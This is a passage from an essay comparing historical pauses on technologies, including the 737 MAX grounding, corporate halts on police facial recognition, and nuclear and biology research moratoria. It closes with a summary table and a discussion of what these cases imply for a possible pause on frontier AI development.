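The FAA approved the design and inspected each new aircraft itself, having previously let Boeing employees do part of that work. Other regulators no longer relied on the FAA's conclusions. Canada and the EU did their own reviews and waited until January 2021 to let the aircraft fly again. Unlike the FAA, they let pilots switch off a distracting false alarm, and the EU temporarily barred the aircraft from some precision landings. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Poor relations between China and the United States may explain part of that delay.

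The repairs made during the 2019 pause appear to have fixed the problem with MCAS, but they dealt with a known design fault and so offered little protection against careless assembly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not replaced its bolts. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and let them return within weeks.

Stopping the 737 MAX was easier than stopping research. Researchers usually need no licence to begin an experiment, can work where inspectors don't look, and may be able to finish before anyone knows they have started. An airliner, by contrast, can't legally fly without a certificate, so regulators only had to suspend an existing permission. Each aircraft has a registration number, and anyone can see it take off. Airlines also had other aircraft to use. The two crashes had left wreckage and flight recorders, so investigators could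 find the fault and say when Boeing had fixed it.

Boeing kept building the 737 MAX for ten months after the grounding began and had more than 400 undelivered aircraft by the time the grounding ended. An AI developer could similarly keep training models during a release pause.

### Facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with a database of known people. Tests in 2018 and 2019 found that several commercial systems made many more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, and a mistake by police can put an innocent person in jail. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large American companies stepped back within four days:

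- IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition.
- Amazon stopped police use of its software, Rekognition, for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules.
- Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law.

Congress passed no such law within the year, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its halt until further notice. The company set no accuracy standard that Rekognition had to meet for the halt to end, though inaccuracy had been a main complaint about it.

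Outsiders cannot easily tell what Amazon's halt covers. In January 2024 a US Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's Rekognition software. Amazon said the halt still applied, but only to comparing faces in criminal investigations, and that the software had other uses, such as finding weapons in images. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometric system that included face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 promise, but critics saw it as a reversal.

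American police could still buy facial recognition from Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, and from older suppliers such as NEC and Idemia. Amazon had been a small supplier to the police, so its halt cost it little and removed few systems from use.

City bans on facial recognition had the force of law. San Francisco passed the first in 2019, and others followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. But several places soon relaxed their restrictions. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after murders rose sharply. Virginia heavily restricted use by local police in 2021 and loosened the rules a year later. The Washington Post also reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their bans by asking neighbouring departments to run searches for them.

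### Comparing the pauses

| Pause | Who had to stop | Could others see a breach? | Who enforced it | Stated end condition | How long it held | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Three countries | Yes, except small underground tests | Nobody | One year at first, then a treaty | Nearly three years | Open testing, then the 1963 treaty |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few laboratories | Partly | Peers and funders | Hazards understood or contained | Seven months | Containment guidelines |
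| Nuclear tests, 1990s onwards | Every nuclear power | Yes, above about 500 tonnes | Nobody | None, as it was meant to lead to a permanent ban | About 30 years among the largest powers | Still in place, with simulations instead of tests |
| GM crop approvals, 1998 | EU governments and the Commission | Yes | A group of governments | Labelling and tracing rules, informally | Over five years | Approved imports and national bans on growing |
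| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | A few research groups | Mostly | The researchers | 60 days at first, then safety conditions | One year | National funding and safety rules |
| US virus research funding, 2014 | 21 projects | Partly, through grant reports | The US government | A new review policy | Three years | A review panel |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Any capable laboratory | Often only if someone announced it | Peers, and the law in some countries | Safety and broad agreement | Three years until a known breach | Stricter law in China |
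| 737 MAX flights, 2019 | Dozens of airlines | Yes | Aviation regulators | Approved repairs and training | 20 months in the US, longer elsewhere | A modified aircraft |
| Face recognition for police, 2020 | Three large companies | Rarely | Each company | One year (Amazon) or a national law (Microsoft) | At least until 2024 at Amazon | Other suppliers and local rules |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | A few laboratories | Unclear | Funders and peers | Compelling evidence of safety | Since December 2024 | Nothing yet |
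| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Dozens of projects | Partly, through grant reports | The US government | A new policy within 120 days | Beyond its deadline | No policy by the deadline |

Having few participants made a pause easier to arrange but did not make it last. The first nuclear halt had three members and collapsed when one left, while dozens of airlines obeyed the grounding because they would otherwise have lost their permission to fly. Visibility did not prevent breaches either. The Soviet Union announced its tests in 1961, and He Jiankui announced the birth of the gene-edited babies. Visibility helped most when someone could punish the breach or when the offender wanted to avoid other countries' response.

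Every pause in the table that began with a fixed period or deadline outlasted it. Eisenhower's one-year pause lasted almost three years, the flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, Amazon's one-year pause became indefinite, and the 120-day deadline for the 2025 funding policy passed without a policy. In each case, those involved underestimated how long it would take to agree on rules. This supports the critics' worry that a temporary AI pause could last longer than intended. The 737 MAX also took much longer to return than Boeing had predicted, but regulators had a list of repairs to check, so the grounding had a clear end.

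Several of the longest pauses lasted partly because people could get most of what they wanted another way. Nuclear powers moved their tests underground and later to computers, European farmers bought imported GM feed, and police used other suppliers of facial recognition. A substitute makes a pause easier to maintain, but it can also defeat the purpose. Simulations have largely served the purpose of the test ban because they don't require exploding a bomb, but when a police department switches from Amazon to Clearview, little changes for the people it wrongly identifies.

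### The problem with famous pauses

These cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often pauses work. Suppose people had proposed 100 pauses on different technologies, of which 20 worked and 80 failed. If historians wrote about half of the successes but only one in 20 of the failures, readers would know of ten successes and four failures, and would conclude that pauses work 71% of the time rather than 20%.

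The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because a scandal like He Jiankui's attracts far more attention than a laboratory that quietly drops a dangerous project, and nobody counts the experiments that never happened. The table leaves out most proposals that nobody adopted, as well as halts too brief for anyone outside the field to notice. It also includes several pauses on similar virus research in one country, which are not independent evidence.

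People may also have chosen to pause when it was easy. Amazon gave up a small business, and no laboratory was close to building a mirror bacterium. Frontier AI models earn their developers billions of dollars, so past pauses, which mostly required giving up less, may make an AI pause look easier than it would be. A fairer study would list every serious proposal for a halt in a few fields, including those nobody adopted, and then check what became of each.
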